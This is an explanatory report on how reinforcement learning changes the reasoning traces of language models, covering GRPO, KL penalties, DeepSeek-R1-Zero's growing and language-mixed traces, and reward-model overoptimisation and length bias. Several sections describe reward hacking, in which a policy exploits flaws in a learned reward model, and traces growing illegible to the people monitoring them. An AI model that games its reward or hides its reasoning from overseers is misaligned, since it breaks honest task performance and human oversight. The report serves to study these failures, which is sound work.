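# Drift in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Traces under Reinforcement Learning

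## How reinforcement learning produces long reasoning traces

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. If asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, it will list the primes, add them up, perhaps add them again to check the total, and then state the result. On hard problems a trace can run to many pages. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

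The score usually depends only on the final answer, but the traces still change a great deal over a long training run, sometimes in ways no developer wanted. Drift here means a change in the traces during training that neither the reward nor the task requires. Some drift is only wasteful or irritating. But people also read traces to check what an AI system is doing, and Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that a trace nobody can follow makes it harder to work out a model's intent or predict its next action.

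### From base model to reasoning trace

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The output continues the prompt but does not necessarily answer it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are a common pattern.

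Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reply "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of each response token given the tokens before it. They normally exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. If the example responses include worked reasoning, the model learns to imitate the reasoning and its wording too.

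A reasoning model writes its response as one continuous stream of tokens with two parts, the trace and the final answer. Tags, or a box around the answer, separate the two. Writing out the working helps because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so later steps can use any intermediate result the model has already written.

### The training loop

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning does not need somebody to write out the reasoning first. The model in training is called the policy, and can be pictured as a probability distribution over all the responses it could write to a given question. The policy writes several responses to each question in a batch, and a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. An update to the network's weights then raises the probability of the responses that scored well and, in most versions, lowers the probability of those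 that scored badly. The updated policy then repeats the process, often on questions it has already attempted.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes imitation (supervised fine-tuning) and reinforcement learning in a single framework. Every method takes a response, computes for each token the change in weights that would make that token more likely, and multiplies the change by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the response comes from a curated dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the response comes from a model, usually the policy itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be large, small or negative.

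Reinforcement learning builds on outputs the model already produces occasionally. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave an example in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. If a model makes 15 guesses at a problem and all of them are wrong, training on that problem teaches it nothing. If at least one guess is correct, training can make the model more likely to produce that answer. The method therefore requires a good base model, and the reasoning traces develop from writing habits that model already has.

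### Two ways to score a response

In the early systems, the reward came from another neural network. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a three-step method that others copied for years. It fine-tuned a base model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human judgements of responses, and then ran reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. A learned reward model is typically a language model adapted to output a single number. People compare pairs of responses, and training teaches the model to score the preferred response higher. The difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the first.

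*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., Ai2, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model's predicted score with a check by a verification function.

Lambert illustrates this with a sum of primes. A response lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, adds them, and ends with 77 in a box. A short pattern search extracts the boxed number, which matches the stored answer, so the reward is 1. If the box held 75, the reward would be 0, however sensible the working. The coding example asks for a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the code and checks that the function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit.

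A learned reward model could also score both of these responses. But its score would estimate what judges tend to like, so a wrong total after confident, tidy working might still score well. There may be little alternative to a reward model when no stored answer or test suite exists. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where clarity and completeness matter and no single answer is correct.

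Verifiers are attractive because they seem harder to exploit than learned reward models. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so it tends to exploit any flaws in the reward model. Reward hacking means gaining reward in this way without doing the intended task better. Lambert reports that most maths and coding set-ups don't use a learned reward model, on the grounds that over-optimisation is much less of a problem there. This position is reasonable for the answers, but it doesn't necessarily extend to the traces, because the check in both examples covers only what comes at the end.

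Sullivan and Koller make this precise. Call the question *x*, the trace *z* and the correct answer *y*. The probability that the policy π gets the question right is a sum over every trace it might write:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this sum is also the expected reward. The wording of *z* affects it only through the answer, so two traces that lead to the correct answer equally often have the same expected reward, even if one is clear English and the other is gibberish. Supervised fine-tuning on questions, traces and answers together does constrain the wording, because its loss penalizes departures from the example traces at every token. An answer-only reward therefore allows the trace to drift, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so in a real run, how far, and in which direction.

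### From rewards to updates: the GRPO advantage

A raw reward of 1 is not very informative by itself. On an easy question nearly every response earns it, while on a hard one a single success out of many attempts is worth learning from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, handles this by comparing each response with others to the same question. For a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of response *i* is

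$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The advantage serves as the coefficient in the update.

Take four responses to the sum of primes, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the right answers stand 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Each squared deviation is 0.25, their average is 0.25, and the square root of that is 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This follows the convention that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, writes out in full, with the squared deviations averaged over the whole group. Software that divides by one less than the group size gives ±0.87 instead.)

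The formula gives rare successes a large advantage. With one right answer in a group of 16, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. When the responses are all right or all wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the question contributes nothing. This is Kambhampati's point, and it explains why, as Lambert describes, developers commonly discard questions before training if the starting model solves them almost always or almost never. They often keep those with a success rate between 20 and 80 per cent.

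GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a response. Suppose that, of the two correct responses to the prime question, one adds eight numbers and stops, while the other digresses into the history of prime numbers, switches to French, and then returns to the problem and adds the eight numbers. Every token in both responses gets +1, including those in the digression. Kambhampati pointed out that training therefore rewards tangents and dead ends along with the useful steps whenever the final answer is right. This does not necessarily make digressions more common. If they tend to precede wrong answers, then over many groups their tokens will receive more negative advantages than positive ones. If they make no difference to the answer, the reward does not consistently encourage or discourage them, and chance or some detail of the algorithm can determine whether they become more common.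 One such detail is that many versions of GRPO divide each response's contribution by its length, which affects how long traces become.

### The KL penalty

One further term in the objective does bear on the wording of the trace. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this setting it compares the policy with a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of that divergence from the reward. Wang and colleagues write the combined objective in a form equivalent to this one, which training tries to make as large as possible:

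$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here *y* is the entire response, including the trace and the answer; π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, and β is a number that the developers choose. 𝔼 means an average over responses that the policy generates. The average of the logarithm over these responses is the KL divergence. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy assigns more probability to text that the reference model would hardly ever generate.

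Suppose the policy has become ten times more likely than the reference model to write some response, and β is 0.001. The penalty is then 0.001 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 0.002, which is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A long trace can have a far larger ratio, since the ratios for its individual tokens multiply. Still, a penalty with a small β restrains the policy only weakly and will not keep it close to the reference model if the reward favors moving away.

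InstructGPT's developers applied a KL penalty at every token to keep the policy from over-optimising the learned reward model. Many later developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty because their runs were longer, they wanted the policy to explore more widely, and they considered verifiers less prone to over-optimisation. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1, all from 2025, among the models trained without it. Dropping the penalty makes sense if the only concern is over-optimising the reward, but it also removes the one term in the basic objective that keeps the language of the trace close to that of the starting model.

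### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early example of this is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek announced in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with no supervised stage. They reasoned that human examples might limit what the model could discover, since people who write out solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts.

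DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with each part inside its own pair of tags, but gave no guidance on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, which a program checked against a reference answer or test cases, and to proper use of the tags, regardless of the text between them. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

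Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. This is the clearest early argument for verifiers, and R1-Zero is a good test of it because the run used almost nothing besides verifiers.

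| Setting | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning beforehand | None |
| Rewards | Correct answer; correct format |
| Questions per training step | 32 |
| Responses sampled per question | 16 |
| Training steps | 10,400 |
| Longest response allowed | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from about step 8,200 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.001 |
| Reference model | Replaced by the latest policy every 400 steps |

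Each step therefore used 512 responses, and the whole run used about 5.3 million. The run made only 1.6 passes over the training questions, which is few for the field. Lambert describes RLVR runs that make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of questions. Training took a little over eight days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

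DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. A fixed reference model would have penalized the policy for its total distance from DeepSeek-V3-Base, but after the first replacement, the penalty measured only how far the policy had moved since the latest replacement. Over 10,400 steps, this created 26 stretches, each with its own starting point. The penalty could slow the policy down, but it didn't limit how far the policy eventually moved. Guo and colleagues chose this design because they expected a policy to move a long way over thousands of steps and wanted room for exploration without losing stability.

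R1-Zero's main result was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor. This was startling at the time because nobody had shown the model a worked solution during the run. By October 2026, Sullivan and Koller described reasoning models as solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Training recipes have also grown more elaborate. Lambert describes a common one that still includes the loop that produced R1-Zero. Developers train several specialist models, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model to match them all.

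R1-Zero's traces changed along with its scores, growing steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start, although the reward had no term for any of these words. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

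Researchers disagree about what R1-Zero's longer traces show. Guo and colleagues take them as evidence that the model developed reflective reasoning by itself. Kambhampati, who peer-reviewed the paper for *Nature*, doubts that the tokens of a trace correspond to steps in solving the problem, and finds it odd to reward only outcomes and then conclude that the model has learned something about process. Guo and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included a good deal of reasoning text, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of R1-Zero's style may therefore have come from the base model, with reinforcement learning amplifying it. These points don't cast doubt on the rise in accuracy, but they do mean that a longer trace full of the word "wait" is not by itself proof of better reasoning.

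DeepSeek did not consider R1-Zero fit for general use, partly because its traces were hard to read. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of readable traces, known as cold-start data. It also added a reward for keeping to one language and brought back learned reward models for general requests.

Four unwanted changes, or artifacts, recur in accounts of this kind of training. Traces can keep lengthening as training goes on, whether or not the extra text improves the answers. They can show overthinking, or reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping, which Guo and colleagues still saw in the finished R1 on simple questions. They can mix languages, as when R1-Zero combined English and Chinese in a single response. They can also become less legible. The evaluation group METR uncovered a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5, reprinted by Sullivan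 and Koller, that consists of stray quotation marks and fragments such as "Ear illusions."

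## What counts as drift in a reasoning trace

Writers on reasoning models use "drift" to mean at least three things: distance from the base model, distance from human language, and change that doesn't improve task performance. A trace can be high on one and low on another, so whether verifiers prevent drift depends partly on which one a writer means.

### Three meanings of the word

Distance from the base model is the easiest form of drift to estimate, because developers have both models and can compare the probabilities they assign. But improvements also increase this distance. The base models in Sullivan and Koller's experiments answered a question and then generated more questions until they hit the length limit. Learning to stop after the answer is an improvement, yet it moves a model away from its starting point. A small distance also does not guarantee a readable trace, since the base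 model may already ramble or mix languages.

Sullivan and Koller are interested in distance from human language. They define the language drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P_{\text{HL}}(z,y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{HL}}(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

where *x*, *z* and *y* are again the question, trace and answer, and P<sub>HL</sub> is the probability that a human would write that trace and answer. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence from human language to the model. It averages over what people write, so it is large when people often write things that the model hardly ever would. Nobody can compute P<sub>HL</sub>. Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown, and in their experiments they use legibility as a stand-in, measured by how well other models can follow the traces.

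Under this definition, a model that always writes clear English can have a higher drift score than one that produces gibberish half the time. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways for a human to phrase a certain proof. Model A nearly always writes the same one, in clear English, and gives each of the others a probability of one in a trillion. Its language drift is about 20.7. Model B spreads half its probability evenly over the 1,000 phrasings and puts the other half on gibberish. Its language drift is log 2, or about 0.7. A's score is about thirty times B's, and it grows without limit as A's probabilities for the other phrasings approach zero.

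Sullivan and Koller's proof that reinforcement learning permits unlimited drift is sound, but unlimited drift in their sense is compatible with perfectly readable traces. In the proof, as with model A, the probability concentrates on a single trace, followed by the right answer. They pick the trace that a human would be least likely to write, but the drift becomes unlimited because every other trace loses its probability. The argument would work just as well with the clearest trace a human could write.

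Averaging over the model's own text instead, as the KL penalty does, ranks the two models more sensibly. A then scores about 7, and B about 13 if a human had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing the gibberish. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this version reverse KL and the other forward KL. A still gets a substantial score merely for lacking variety. The result also depends on which humans we count. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether language mixing is drift on their definition, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

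This report counts a change in the traces as drift if it arose during training and the model could do the task equally well without it. This is the meaning that matters most for judging a training method. Testing for drift requires removing or rewriting the changed text and checking whether accuracy falls. Sullivan and Koller cite a finding by Jose (2025) that deleting illegible passages from traces considerably harmed performance, so those passages are not drift under this definition. They are still a problem for anyone trying to monitor the model, so legibility needs to be tracked separately.

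### What an ideal training run does to style

It helps to know what training would do to the style of the traces if it worked perfectly. For a single question, with *y* now standing for the whole response, the objective with a KL penalty is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

and the probabilities must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of one response, and set the result to zero:

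$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every response, rearranging gives log π(*y*) = log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence, hence the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

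If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, and then rescales all the probabilities. Any two correct responses therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds at any β, so a weaker penalty makes wrong responses less likely without changing the mix of correct ones.

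Suppose that 8% of a reference model's responses are correct and in English, 2% are correct and in a mixture of languages, 89% are wrong and in English, and 1% are wrong and in a mixture. This example uses a factor of 1,000, which corresponds to a β of about 0.145.

| Response | Before | Weight after multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, English | 8% | 8,000 | 79.3% |
| Correct, mixed | 2% | 2,000 | 19.8% |
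| Wrong, English | 89% | 89 | 0.9% |
| Wrong, mixed | 1% | 1 | 0.01% |
| Total | 100% | 10,090 | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 10% to 99% over training, and language mixing rises from 3% to about 20%, although the reward does not depend on language. Among correct responses, English outnumbers mixed 4 to 1 both before and after training. Mixing becomes more common because most of the wrong answers that training removes are in English. Before training, two-thirds of the mixed responses were correct, compared with about one in twelve of the English ones.

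In this example mixing can never exceed 20%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks towards zero the ideal policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to its correct responses. Here that is 80% English and 20% mixed. Dymetman also gives the accuracy μ that a given β should produce, starting from a reference accuracy *A*:

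$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-A) + A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The optimal policy is 90% accurate at a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and at a β of 0.45 if the reference model is right half the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a β of 0.001, which is so much smaller that the optimal policy would give almost no wrong answers.

The result also holds for GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives GRPO's ideal policy at each step, leaving out clipping, which limits the size of updates. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the multiplying factor from one step to the next, but the factor still depends only on whether the response is correct. Replacing the reference model partway through training, as DeepSeek did, doesn't change the odds between correct responses either, because each new round multiplies their probabilities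 by the same factor.

The example also shows why distance from the base model is a poor measure of drift. The ideal policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 2.2, and all of it comes from the change in accuracy. A policy with the same accuracy that wrote all its correct answers in English would have a higher divergence, about 2.5. The KL penalty would therefore slightly discourage the switch to English.

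### Selection

The rise in language mixing from 3% to 20% is a case of selection, in which a style spreads because it correlates with correct answers, whether or not it helps produce them. Switching languages may have made the calculation easier, or the model may have learned its best mathematics from bilingual text and would have done just as well if it had stuck to English. The ideal policy is the same in both cases, but the extra mixing counts as drift only in the second.

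Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, give the clearest experimental evidence of selection. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew which styles of solution each had been trained on. One dataset, TinyGSM, contained solutions written as code, another used a different code format, and a third used ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, mostly using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Within the first pass over the questions, the models generally settled on one format, usually the one in which the base model had been most accurate, and nearly abandoned the others. One model with 150 million parameters began with 28% of its responses in the TinyGSM style and 62% in the other code format, but ended up writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM style.

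Models did not always converge on the format that was most accurate at the start. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival code format in pretraining, the model converged on that format even though its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate, and its final accuracy was lower. Selection could still explain this if the less accurate format was common enough to supply most of the correct responses. That explanation doesn't work for a model with a billion parameters, which converged on prose even though prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, the outcome depends on how accurate each style becomes during training, which the calculation above leaves out because it holds each style's accuracy fixed.

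A reasoning style can also become more common because of the mix of problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a controlled study with models that could reason forwards or backwards, training led the models to use whichever pattern suited each problem. When 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the traces used it. Someone who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that training had made the models more likely to reason forwards on any problem.

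### Artifacts of the training algorithm

Real training runs don't reach the ideal policy, and some of their deviations from it are systematic. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO without a KL penalty, treating each type of response as an option with its own score. Among equally correct types, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. In the worked example, mixing would disappear. If the reference model had written 5% correct mixed responses and 4% correct English ones, English would disappear instead.

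*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a small classifier that can express the same answer in several styles, such as "4" and "four", with a reward that ignores style. Each update changes an option's score in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. Liang and colleagues prove that exact updates therefore never create a preference between styles that start out equally probable. But if one style of a rewarded answer is four times as probable as another, its score rises four times as much, so the update itself widens the gap.

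A KL penalty should counteract this, since its optimum preserves the original odds, but in practice it often fails to. In Dymetman's example, a sequence of three tokens is correct if the first and last match, and the filtered model gives some probability to all nine correct sequences. The policy could see only the preceding token, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. With β set to 0.1, the policy put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. A more flexible policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when β was small, which suggests that the optimisation method contributes to the collapse, as well as the limits of the model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as merely opposing it. This seems slightly off for right-or-wrong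 rewards, because every policy that is always correct earns the same expected reward, however varied its responses. The narrowing comes from how training arrives at such a policy.

Larger models also narrow to fewer strategies. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of traces that an update tends to make more or less likely together. They prove that, under certain assumptions about step size and trace length, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate on one strategy per question. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy eventually fell sharply, even with a KL penalty. Their argument for why a fixed KL penalty fails applies when one strategy earns clearly more reward than the next best, so it concerns selection by reward as much as artifacts.

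Clipping may itself amplify habits the model already has. It stops a single update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how this could amplify existing habits and reports a dispute over whether it does.

Random rewards offer a way to check, since a reward unrelated to the response can't select for anything. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the evidence. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for genuine rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping amplified Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first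 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, so clipping is a plausible but unproven source of drift.

### Wandering

Some changes have no systematic cause. A model learns from a limited number of sampled responses, and if one of two equally good phrasings happens to appear more often among the correct ones, the update favours it. The next batch starts from the new proportions. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses the same process in collections of text that models repeatedly rewrite, using a model of neutral genetic drift from biology. A neutral variant's share stays the same on average from one generation to the next, but random fluctuations accumulate until the variant has either vanished or taken over.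 Its chance of taking over equals its starting share.

In the worked example, 20% of the correct responses are mixed. An ideal run would leave that share at 20%, while the GRPO dynamics that Rad and colleagues describe would reduce it to zero every time. Chance alone would take it to 100% in about one run in five and to zero in the rest. Repeating a run with different random seeds should therefore help separate wandering from the other two causes, which would tend to push every run the same way. Sullivan and Koller repeated their runs, and where traces became less legible, each run seemed to have developed its own peculiarities, which suggests that chance played a part.

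The KL penalty limits wandering by pulling the proportions back towards those of the reference model, though only weakly at the usual settings. Wandering should also slow down as the model masters its training questions, because a group of responses that are all correct gives GRPO no learning signal. At 99% accuracy, about 85% of groups of 16 are all correct. A steady supply of new, difficult questions would keep the wandering going.

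It is often hard to tell which cause produced a particular change. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on TinyGSM alone and tracked small conventions in its code during reinforcement learning. At first the model used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptive text at the top of each solution, but by the end it had settled on one kind. Python accepts both, so the choice could not have affected the answer. The style it settled on may have been more common in the better solutions, more common at the start, or favored by chance.

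## Drift caused by learned reward models

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives every correct response the same reward, so an ideal training run leaves the odds between two correct responses unchanged. A learned reward model gives almost every response a different score. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the formula for the ideal policy implies that training multiplies the odds between them by *e*<sup>(r₁ − r₂)/β</sup>. Suppose the reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers 0.1 higher. With β at 0.04, the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one rise by a factor of *e*<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12. A slight bias in the reward model can therefore greatly change how the policy writes.

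### Why the scores become unreliable

A reward model typically learns from comparisons of responses that a language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. Its scores may be fairly accurate for such responses, but a high score can mean either that a response is good or that the reward model overrates it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus random error. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, a response that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point above average in quality. Quality still rises with the score, so such random error can't explain why a model would get worse with more training.

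A decline occurs only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the score keeps rising even after the extra text stops helping.

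### Measuring the decline

Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they trained policies against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

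The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and *R* is the gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations. The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is not the KL coefficient). *R* peaks where its derivative, α − β log *d* − β, is zero. This happens at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, where the gain is β times *d*.

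With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at *d* = *e*², or about 7.4:

| *d* | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

By the last row, further training has cancelled all of the earlier gain. The peak is also very sensitive to β. Reducing β by a tenth, to 0.18, nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak, to 106, and raises the gain there to 1.86. In the experiments, larger proxies had smaller values of β, while α hardly changed, so a better reward model mainly allowed more training before the decline. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

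The curve is a fit to data and doesn't come from a theory. It can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger, partly because Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The formula they chose for it using values of *n* up to 1,000 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

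One of their best-of-*n* examples shows both the problem and a weakness of the experiment. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose one about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model is also a learned reward model with flaws. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any difference between the gold labels and what people want.

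If outdated comparisons cause the decline, collecting new ones during training should help. Gao and colleagues estimate that training in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gain. In the example above, two stages would raise the gain at *d* = 7.4 from 1.48 to about 2.5. The estimate, which they did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add up.

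### Later work on the curve

The same curve appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses and found that the formula fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise finds overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, direct alignment and methods that only select among responses.

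Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this ceiling. More comparisons raise it very slowly. If the gain were proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

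Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The √log *M* rule fitted the highest gold score closely, although log *M* without the square root did about as well for the smallest proxies. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning. The theorem also limits how good the result can be but does not predict that it will get worse, so the decline still needs an explanation like the one Gao and colleagues give.

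### Length bias

The best-documented flaw in learned reward models is a preference for long responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on a technical forum, and RLCD has dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

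| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| How often the preferred response was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

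Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting responses into 20-token bands and comparing scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, scores within a band barely changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer responses. The effect was weaker on Stack, perhaps because its responses were already close to the length limit before training.

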